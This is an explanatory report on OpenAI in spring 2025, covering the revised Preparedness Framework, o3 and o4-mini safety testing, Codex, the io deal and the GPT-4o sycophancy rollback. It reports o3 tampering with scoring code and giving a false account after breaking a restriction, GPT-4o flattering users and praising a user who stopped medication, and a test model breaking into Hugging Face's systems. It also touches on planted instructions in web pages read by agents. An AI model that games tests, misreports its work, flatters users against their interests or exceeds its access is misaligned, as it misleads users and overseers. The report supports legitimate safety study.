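# OpenAI from April to June 2025: safety testing, the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and nonprofit control

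## What was OpenAI in spring 2025, and what did it release and buy?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Between April and June 2025, the company rewrote its policy on dangerous AI capabilities, released two strong new models, withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users and gave up a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It also launched a programming agent and agreed to its largest acquisition yet. In most of these decisions, OpenAI's promises about safety and its mission conflicted with its need to release products and raise money.

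In a letter to employees that board chair Bret Taylor published in May 2025, Altman recalled OpenAI's early team sitting around a kitchen table, wondering what research to do, with no thought of products. By 2019 the cost of training models had outgrown what donors would give, so OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit. Investors' profits were capped. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary, so directors charged with the mission could overrule the investors.

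On 31 March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. Part of the money depended on the company restructuring. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, a figure that TBPN Digest's *OpenAI launches Codex, a cloud-based software engineering agent* (2025) repeated in mid-May. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had roughly 5,000 employees.

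A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. Post-training is the later stage of training that turns this predictor into an assistant with a particular behaviour. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. A system card is the report on safety testing that a developer publishes with a model. In the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI described them as the first release under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, its policy for measuring and guarding against AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI placed both models below the framework's High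 threshold.

### The quarter in dates

- 15 April: OpenAI publishes version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.
- 16 April: OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini, together with Codex CLI, a coding tool.
- 25 April: OpenAI updates GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT.
- 28 April: OpenAI begins to withdraw the update after complaints that the model flatters users.
- 5 May: OpenAI announces that its nonprofit will keep control of the business.
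- 16 May: OpenAI launches Codex, a coding agent that runs in the cloud.
- 21 May: OpenAI announces that it will buy io, a device company co-founded by the designer Jony Ive.
- 3 June: OpenAI lets users give Codex access to the internet.
- 9 June: The startup iyO sues OpenAI and io over the name "io".
- 18 June: Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, publish "The OpenAI Files".
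- 20 June: A federal judge temporarily bars OpenAI from using the name "io".

### Codex

OpenAI has reused the name Codex, which causes some confusion. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) traces the name to a 2021 model that powered the original GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. Codex CLI, released in April 2025, is a small open-source program that runs in a terminal on the developer's own computer, and the developer works alongside it. The Codex released on 16 May runs on remote servers, so a developer can give it several jobs at once and do something else while it works.

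OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes how Codex handles a task. The developer types the task into ChatGPT and clicks "Code". The system opens a sandbox, an isolated environment in the cloud, and loads it with the developer's repository (the project's files and their history). The agent reads and edits files there and runs commands, including the project's own tests. After 1 to 30 minutes, it commits its changes (records them in the sandbox copy) and reports what it did, citing terminal logs and test results. The real project stays unchanged while the developer reads the changes, asks for revisions, and decides whether to merge them.

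Codex also has an "Ask" button for questions about the code. The developer Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI Codex* that this mode works on a read-only copy and starts faster, and that a coding task took about 8 to 10 minutes. Developers can steer the agent with a text file named AGENTS.md, which explains the project's conventions and the tests to run. OpenAI published the agent's standing instructions at launch, and they require it to run every check listed in an AGENTS.md file after finishing its changes, even if they look trivial.

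The model inside, codex-1, is a version of o3 that OpenAI trained further by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. OpenAI trained it to write code in a human style, follow instructions exactly, and run tests repeatedly until they passed. The company reported that codex-1 produced cleaner patches than o3 did. Its evidence included a benchmark of its own engineering tasks and results on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, from which it left out 23 problems that would not run on its infrastructure.

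When a model is trained to keep going until the tests pass, the easiest way to pass can be to tamper with them. In outside testing before its release, o3 had sometimes interfered with the code that scored it. OpenAI responded by making the agent's work checkable. The company said that users can trace each step through logs and test output, and that the agent openly reports when tests fail. But it also called it "essential" that users review all of the agent's code by hand before running it. The safeguard therefore depends on users, and someone who has handed off five tasks at once may not read every line.

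On the day of the launch, OpenAI (2025) published an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card rather than a new card for codex-1. The addendum described how OpenAI had trained the model and how each agent ran in its own container. OpenAI had also trained Codex to refuse requests for malicious software, and cited the addendum for the evaluations behind this. It acknowledged that these requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones, because work such as low-level kernel engineering can use the same techniques as malware.

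The container had no internet access. While it worked, the agent could reach only the code the user had supplied and the software the user's setup script had already installed. This was a simple and strong safeguard, because web pages can contain planted instructions that an agent mistakes for its user's, and an agent with a connection can send private code to a stranger. Neither can happen without a connection, though planted text in the repository itself remains a problem. Eighteen days later, OpenAI opened Codex to subscribers of the $20-a-month Plus plan and let users turn on internet access during tasks. The addendum's description of a container with no connection no longer applied to users who did so.

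OpenAI called the May version a research preview. It could not take images as input, and users could not correct the agent mid-task. The company ended the preview with a general release in October 2025. In late 2026 Codex is still its coding agent, running on models several generations newer than codex-1.

### io

OpenAI moved into hardware on 21 May, five days after the Codex launch. In *A letter from Sam & Jony*, Altman and Ive (2025) announced that OpenAI would merge with io Products, a startup Ive had founded a year earlier with Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. Ive had been Apple's chief designer for many years, and his design collective, LoveFrom, had been collaborating quietly with OpenAI for two years.

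Altman and Ive did not mention a price, but the press reported $6.5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires Jony Ive’s io Products in $6.5B all-stock deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI already held 23% of io from an earlier investment and would pay $5 billion in its own shares for the other 77%, which implies a value of about $6.5 billion for all of io. At OpenAI's March valuation, the payment was worth less than 2% of the company, but Fortune reported that the acquisition was OpenAI's largest to date. It brought in about 55 engineers and designers, and io had no product on the market.

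The merger closed on 9 July 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI and Jony Ive's startup seal the deal* lists Cannon, Hankey and Tan among OpenAI's new employees. Ive and LoveFrom remain independent while taking on what the two companies call "deep design and creative responsibilities" across OpenAI.

iyO, a startup developing AI-driven earphones, sued for trademark infringement on 9 June, arguing that "io" sounds the same as its own name. After the judge issued a temporary restraining order on 20 June, OpenAI took the deal's announcement and video offline. People who noticed wondered whether the deal was in trouble until spokespeople said the trademark dispute was the reason for the removal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jony Ive Deal Removed From OpenAI Site Over Trademark Suit* (2025).

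Altman said in a written declaration for OpenAI's defence that he and Ive had chosen the name two years before as a reference to "input/output" and had acquired the domain io.com in August 2023 (Fortune, 2025). When iyO's founder, Jason Rugolo, asked Altman for funding in early 2025, Altman declined because he was working on "something competitive". OpenAI said Rugolo had also suggested that it buy iyO for $200 million (9to5Mac, *Sam Altman and Jony Ive lose appeal over ‘io’ name*). Altman called the suit "silly, disappointing and wrong".

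None of this helped much in court, because the case depended on what customers would believe. The legal theory was reverse confusion, in which a large newcomer uses a name so widely that customers who meet the smaller firm that had it first assume they are dealing with the newcomer. An appeals court upheld the restraining order in December 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI decided not to use "io" for products, marketing or company branding, and argued that there was nothing left to forbid.

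Judge Trina Thompson disagreed. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), dated 23 April, she held that a defendant who stops voluntarily must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not return. iyO had found eight trademark applications for similar marks, covering computer hardware, in the name of a company called Weynorth Limited. When iyO asked for documents about Weynorth, OpenAI's side objected without saying whether it was connected to the company. The defendants waited until the day of the hearing to tell the court that the applications had been abandoned four days earlier, and Thompson declined to consider so late an argument. She added that an injunction would burden OpenAI little if it really has dropped the name. But she found that how carefully customers choose favored neither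 side, since iyO sells a $999 custom-fitted product to enthusiasts, who might well tell the two brands apart.

iyO had already widened the case before that ruling. In March 2026 it amended its complaint to add Tan as a defendant, alleging that he had obtained its trade secrets through a former iyO executive. In late July 2026 the two sides told the court that they had settled in principle, and Thompson gave them until 6 August to file for dismissal or report on their progress, according to 9to5Mac's *iyO’s trademark lawsuit against OpenAI and Jony Ive paused over settlement talks* (2026).

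On 10 July 2026 Apple (2026) sued OpenAI's nonprofit, its business, its io subsidiary, Tan and the engineer Chang Liu, alleging that former Apple employees had stolen trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit. Tan is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Fortune (2026) noted that Ive is not a defendant, and OpenAI told the magazine that it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets. The suit is awkward for both companies because they are still partners in building ChatGPT into Apple's products. In October, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed material and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices while the case continues. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI has since alleged that a former employee gave Apple confidential files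 about an unreleased AI product, and has asked for time to investigate and perhaps countersue.

In May 2025, the aim was to have a device ready by 2026. By February 2026, The Information was reporting a smart speaker with a camera, due in early 2027, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). Bloomberg later reported that the device would have a battery, moving parts and no screen. It then reported a doughnut shape, a price above $300 and a possible launch in 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* OpenAI has confirmed much less. Its president, Brockman, said in July 2026 that a "family of devices" was "coming soon" but gave no date, according to Gangwar's *Not just one* (2026).

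## What did the new Preparedness Framework require, and how were o3 and o4-mini tested?

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. OpenAI writes the policy and judges its own compliance. At the time, safety testing was voluntary in the United States and Britain, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted.

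OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, that means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms, including most harm to individual users, through other policies.

### From a capability to a decision

OpenAI first decides which capabilities to watch. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

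- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would reach the scale described above.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

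Version 2 of the framework has three Tracked Categories, each with two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
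| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

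Version 2 required OpenAI to have safeguards in place before releasing a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability also needed safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. Version 2 did not specify any safeguards that met the Critical standard, so it required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified some.

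Five other capabilities are Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. They are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging (performing worse in a test than in real use).

Every covered model first goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. OpenAI decides in advance which score suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold. A model gets a slower "deep dive" only when the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee, wants more evidence. Deep dives include laboratory studies, attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and work by outside evaluators.

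OpenAI's staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the SAG, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, which safeguards would prevent this, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

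OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. The leadership also appoints the SAG's chair, as well as its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision, but OpenAI does not need its approval before a launch.

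In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions the framework requires, encourages or merely allows. They concluded that it lets the chief executive release systems with very dangerous capabilities. OpenAI says it will not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But the policy does not quantify "sufficiently", and the person who decides whether a model has met the standard may also accept whatever risk remains.

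*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted soon after the release, is more positive about the framework's structure. It credits version 2 with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together and taking seriously the risk that a misaligned model causes harm while OpenAI uses it internally. But it concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

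### What changed from the 2023 version

The first version graded models as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards on. OpenAI now calls rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a flawed approach, and assesses each safeguard separately instead. This is an improvement, because a model that refuses every question in a test scores low, but that score is little evidence of whether a determined user could get around the refusals.

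OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no operational part in its work. This makes the public verdict less informative, since a model just short of High now receives the same label as one nowhere near it.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will handle that risk through the Model Spec (its public document on how models should behave), limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm.

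The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, responded by quoting OpenAI's own 2023 threshold, which said a model at the Critical level of persuasion could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Mowshowitz argued that society could not handle such a model even with advance warning, and that the point of a preparedness policy is to measure risks long before they arrive. His objection is strong for Critical-level persuasion but weaker for ordinary political spam, which he agrees belongs elsewhere. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It gives "harmful manipulation" its own risk tier, so a closely related risk is back in a formal policy, though not in the Preparedness Framework.

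Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company had left a change out of its list. By his account, the 2023 version required safety tests of models that testers had fine-tuned, or trained further, to bring out a dangerous skill. In version 2, OpenAI mentions such training only as an example of what it should do before releasing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or retrain it. In the change log, OpenAI refers to "a range of techniques" but, as Adler said, does not mention reducing the commitment.

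OpenAI reasons that a test should match the access an attacker would have, and someone who uses o3 through ChatGPT cannot retrain it, though someone who stole the weights could. Version 2 of the framework still calls for tests on a variant of the model that almost never refuses, which reveal some of what fine-tuning would.

Another new clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI's argument is that its own safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements in that capability area only if all of the following hold:

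- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back this up.

These conditions are stricter than a promise to match the competition. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the first, and a rival with no safeguards sets a very low bar for the third. Under a less noticed passage, the SAG also weighs the risk that other companies' models already pose, even when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. OpenAI does not commit to telling the public when the SAG does this.

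### o3 and o4-mini as the first case

OpenAI ran automated tests throughout the training of o3 and o4-mini and again on the versions it was about to launch. It also built "helpful-only" variants that do not refuse, because a refusal hides whether a model could have answered.

Biology came closest to the High threshold. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, only a helpful-only version of o3 with web access beat the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs (42%), and no version reached the experts' consensus score (54%). On multiple-choice questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, both models scored above the 80th percentile of experts (63%) but below the experts' consensus score (80%). OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It added that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would meet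 the definition of High.

In cybersecurity, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking exercises when given 12 attempts at each. OpenAI judged this too low for High but did not say what score would have been enough. Stronger evidence that the models fell short of High came from a simulated attack on the network of a small online shop. Neither model could complete it alone or with hints, although both often succeeded when OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code. In separate challenges run by the security firm Pattern Labs, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

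The SAG placed both models below High in all three categories, so OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report. It still added protections in the areas the framework tracks.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, spent 15 days testing earlier versions of the two models. It estimated that o3 could complete half of the tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and o4-mini half of those that take about an hour and a quarter. These task lengths, called time horizons, were longer than those of other public models and exceeded METR's own projections. Some of the most worrying test findings concerned the models' honesty, for which version 2 of the framework has no threshold.

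METR also found o3 reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended. o3 did this in about 1% of all attempts, but much more often on some tasks. On one task, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR counted successful hacks as failures, so they did not inflate o3's time horizon. METR saw no sign in o3's outputs that the model was hiding its abilities, but cautioned that outputs alone might not reveal this.

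Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave the models goals and strongly nudged them to pursue those goals. Both schemed less than the earlier model o1, but they still deceived at times. In some tests o3 broke a restriction it had been told to respect, and in one case the model being tested then gave a false account of what it had done. Apollo also found that o3 could sabotage other AI systems when instructed to, which measures ability rather than inclination. Apollo thought catastrophic harm from scheming was unlikely but smaller harms were possible, such as a model misleading a programmer about a mistake the model had made.

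o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more often than the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts concerning people. The hallucination rate was 0.33 for o3 and 0.48 for the smaller o4-mini, compared with 0.16 for o1. o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1 (0.59 compared with 0.47). OpenAI attributed these results to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false, and said that finding the cause would take more research.

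The system card on OpenAI's website is dated March 2024, more than a year too early. It also includes tests of the models' reasoning that OpenAI added in April 2026, which played no part in the launch decision.

### Was the testing rushed?

Shortly before the launch, the Financial Times cited eight people who said OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days for safety tests that had once taken months. OpenAI disputed that it was cutting corners. Johannes Heidecke, whom The Decoder describes as chief of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

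In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI similarly argues that reasoning models can improve without as much new training, so it releases models more often and wants tests that can keep pace. It also says that periodic deep dives should check whether the automated tests measure the right things.

METR's experience partly supports the complaint. It wrote that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time, which TechCrunch reported as a sign of haste. TechCrunch later clarified that METR had not meant to imply that it had less time for o3 than for o1, so the remark is evidence that testing time was short but doesn't show that it was shrinking. The fifteen days also cover only one group's testing. The US and British government AI safety institutes had early access too, and OpenAI had run its own tests during training.

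The Financial Times' sources and OpenAI may partly have been describing different kinds of testing. Automated tests can cover many versions of a model quickly, while people looking for unexpected dangers need time with a version close to the final one. According to OpenAI's summary, METR also warned that tests of a finished model give outsiders only limited assurance. A longer deadline would not solve that problem. METR suggested testing during development and checking for sandbagging.

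### GPT-4.1 and the Preparedness team

On 14 April, the day before version 2 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, without a system card. The company said GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. The next day OpenAI promised to publish its Preparedness findings "with each frontier model release".

The two statements do not literally conflict, but much depends on the meaning of "frontier". In version 2, OpenAI gives o1 and o3 as examples but does not define the term. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides. Outsiders therefore had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-4.1 needed no published safety report.

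The head of Preparedness changed jobs around the time OpenAI rewrote its main safety policy. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over the role in 2024, announced in spring 2025 that he had become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI to return to hands-on technical work. His move does not show that he disagreed with the company. OpenAI said that the SAG now governed the framework.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

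### Which models reached High, and which version applies now?

OpenAI's forecast about biology came true within three months. In July 2025, as a precaution, the company treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology and chemistry. GPT-5.3-Codex received the first High rating in cybersecurity in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol later received the same rating, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

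In that announcement, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Shortly before, during a test, a different OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and it held back a larger run until 28 August.

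On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates it Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It did not do so in time. The September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version, and OpenAI described the new safeguards in blog posts and the system card instead. While the company worked out these safeguards, it continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls.

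Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in progress.

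Version 2 is still the published framework in late 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, uses its three Tracked Categories. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High in self-improvement, but the accompanying GPT-6.2 Sol is not. The only specific safeguards in version 2 for a High rating in self-improvement are security controls.

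## Why did GPT-4o become sycophantic, and why was it released anyway?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The Preparedness Framework deals only with severe harm, so it does not cover sycophancy. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, so when OpenAI made it more sycophantic in April 2025, the change reached everyone who had not picked another model.

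### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". The company said little else because it expected the change to be subtle, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts of what went wrong.

Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). When another user proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it (VentureBeat, 2025).

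Other replies were dangerous. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that ChatGPT told a Reddit user who had decided to stop taking medication, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". In a similar case listed in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

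These examples come from users' own posts and screenshots, and OpenAI declined to comment on the first medication case. VentureBeat noted that one user who described paranoid delusions was pretending. But the model could not have detected this, and someone in a real crisis might have typed the same words.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This was quick but did not change the model itself. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

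On 29 April OpenAI published a short explanation. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" but welcomed the much longer one of 2 May. In that second post, OpenAI acknowledged that besides flattering users, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

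The rollback restored a version of GPT-4o from late March, known internally as GG, that was still sycophantic. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI post-trains ChatGPT's models in two stages. First, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then reinforcement learning makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highest on a set of reward signals. These signals include whether an answer is correct, follows the Model Spec and is liked by users, and OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give each one.

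The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose training uses only two signals, quality and user approval, and gives approval a weight of *w*. An answer's score is then (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

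| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total, *w* = 0.2 | Total, *w* = 0.3 | Total, *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*, so they are equal when the weight *w* is one third. Training favours the candid answer below that weight and the flattering one above it, even though the answers themselves haven't changed. Suppose the weight starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each raise it by 0.1. If an engineer tests either change alone, the weight is 0.3 and the candid answer still has the higher total. With both changes in place, the weight is 0.4 and the flattering answer has the higher total.

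OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It did not publish the real weights, or any experiment that removed the changes one at a time to see which mattered. It said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries supports the main point. They wrote that teams that examined the update's ingredients concluded that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

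Earlier research also supports the idea that approval can reward wrong answers. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that models trained to predict human preferences often rate a well-written answer that confirms a misconception above an accurate one that contradicts the user.

Some details remain unclear. In its first postmortem, OpenAI described training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of its normal method, but in the second it described the signal as an addition in this update. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also blamed the system prompt that the update launched with. The March version was already too flattering, so the new signal can explain why the problem suddenly got worse, but probably not how it started.

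### The decision to release

OpenAI put each ChatGPT update through several checks. The table shows what each check covered and how the April update did, according to OpenAI and the New York Times.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
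| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Staff who know the Model Spec talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | A small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings, preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |

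None of the checks OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic, and it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made that research part of the release process. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test could not reliably detect sycophancy because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to judge the result. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on such a test because they liked the flattery.

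Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give the fullest account of the decision. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and chose a handful for A/B testing. One version, which they called HH, stood out. It raised the rate at which users returned each day, and daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure at OpenAI.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH. A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off because it did too much to prolong the conversation and agreed with the user too effusively. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

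OpenAI described a vaguer warning. It said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But it also admitted that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The Times' and OpenAI's accounts are partly compatible if people talked about sycophancy on Slack but nobody recorded it as a formal finding. If the Times' sources are right, though, OpenAI knew what kind of problem it had when it chose to launch.

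The headline of an article reposted in ISPR's *Perils of presence* said that OpenAI had overruled its experts, and Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results outweigh the vibe checks. OpenAI's account largely supports these criticisms. The company wrote that it had considered whether to hold the update back on the testers' "subjective flags" alone, had launched it because users liked it, and had made "the wrong call".

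It is less clear that anyone involved in testing asked for a delay. Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release, but neither OpenAI's postmortems nor the Times investigation names the person.

Georgetown Law also links the failure to OpenAI's loss of safety staff, the reports of shortened testing, and the removal of persuasion from the Preparedness Framework ten days before the release. These are relevant to the company's priorities but are weak evidence about the cause. Longer testing might have given the experts more time to make their case, but without a test for sycophancy, the scores would have looked just as good.

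### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In the 2 May postmortem OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates:

- It would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
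- It would give expert testing more weight in the final decision.
- In some cases it would let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most, because it would have changed the decision in April, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

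Just over a week later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company was now training directly against sycophancy, by scoring answers for it and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

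Those are large improvements, though OpenAI measured them itself. A model trained on a sycophancy score may also learn what the scoring system detects. In April, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had written that GPT-4o attracted attention because it was so bad at flattery, and that later models would flatter too skilfully to be easily detected. The drop in real conversations is better evidence than the fixed test, but it also depends on recognising sycophancy. The card also gives no score at which OpenAI would have blocked the launch.

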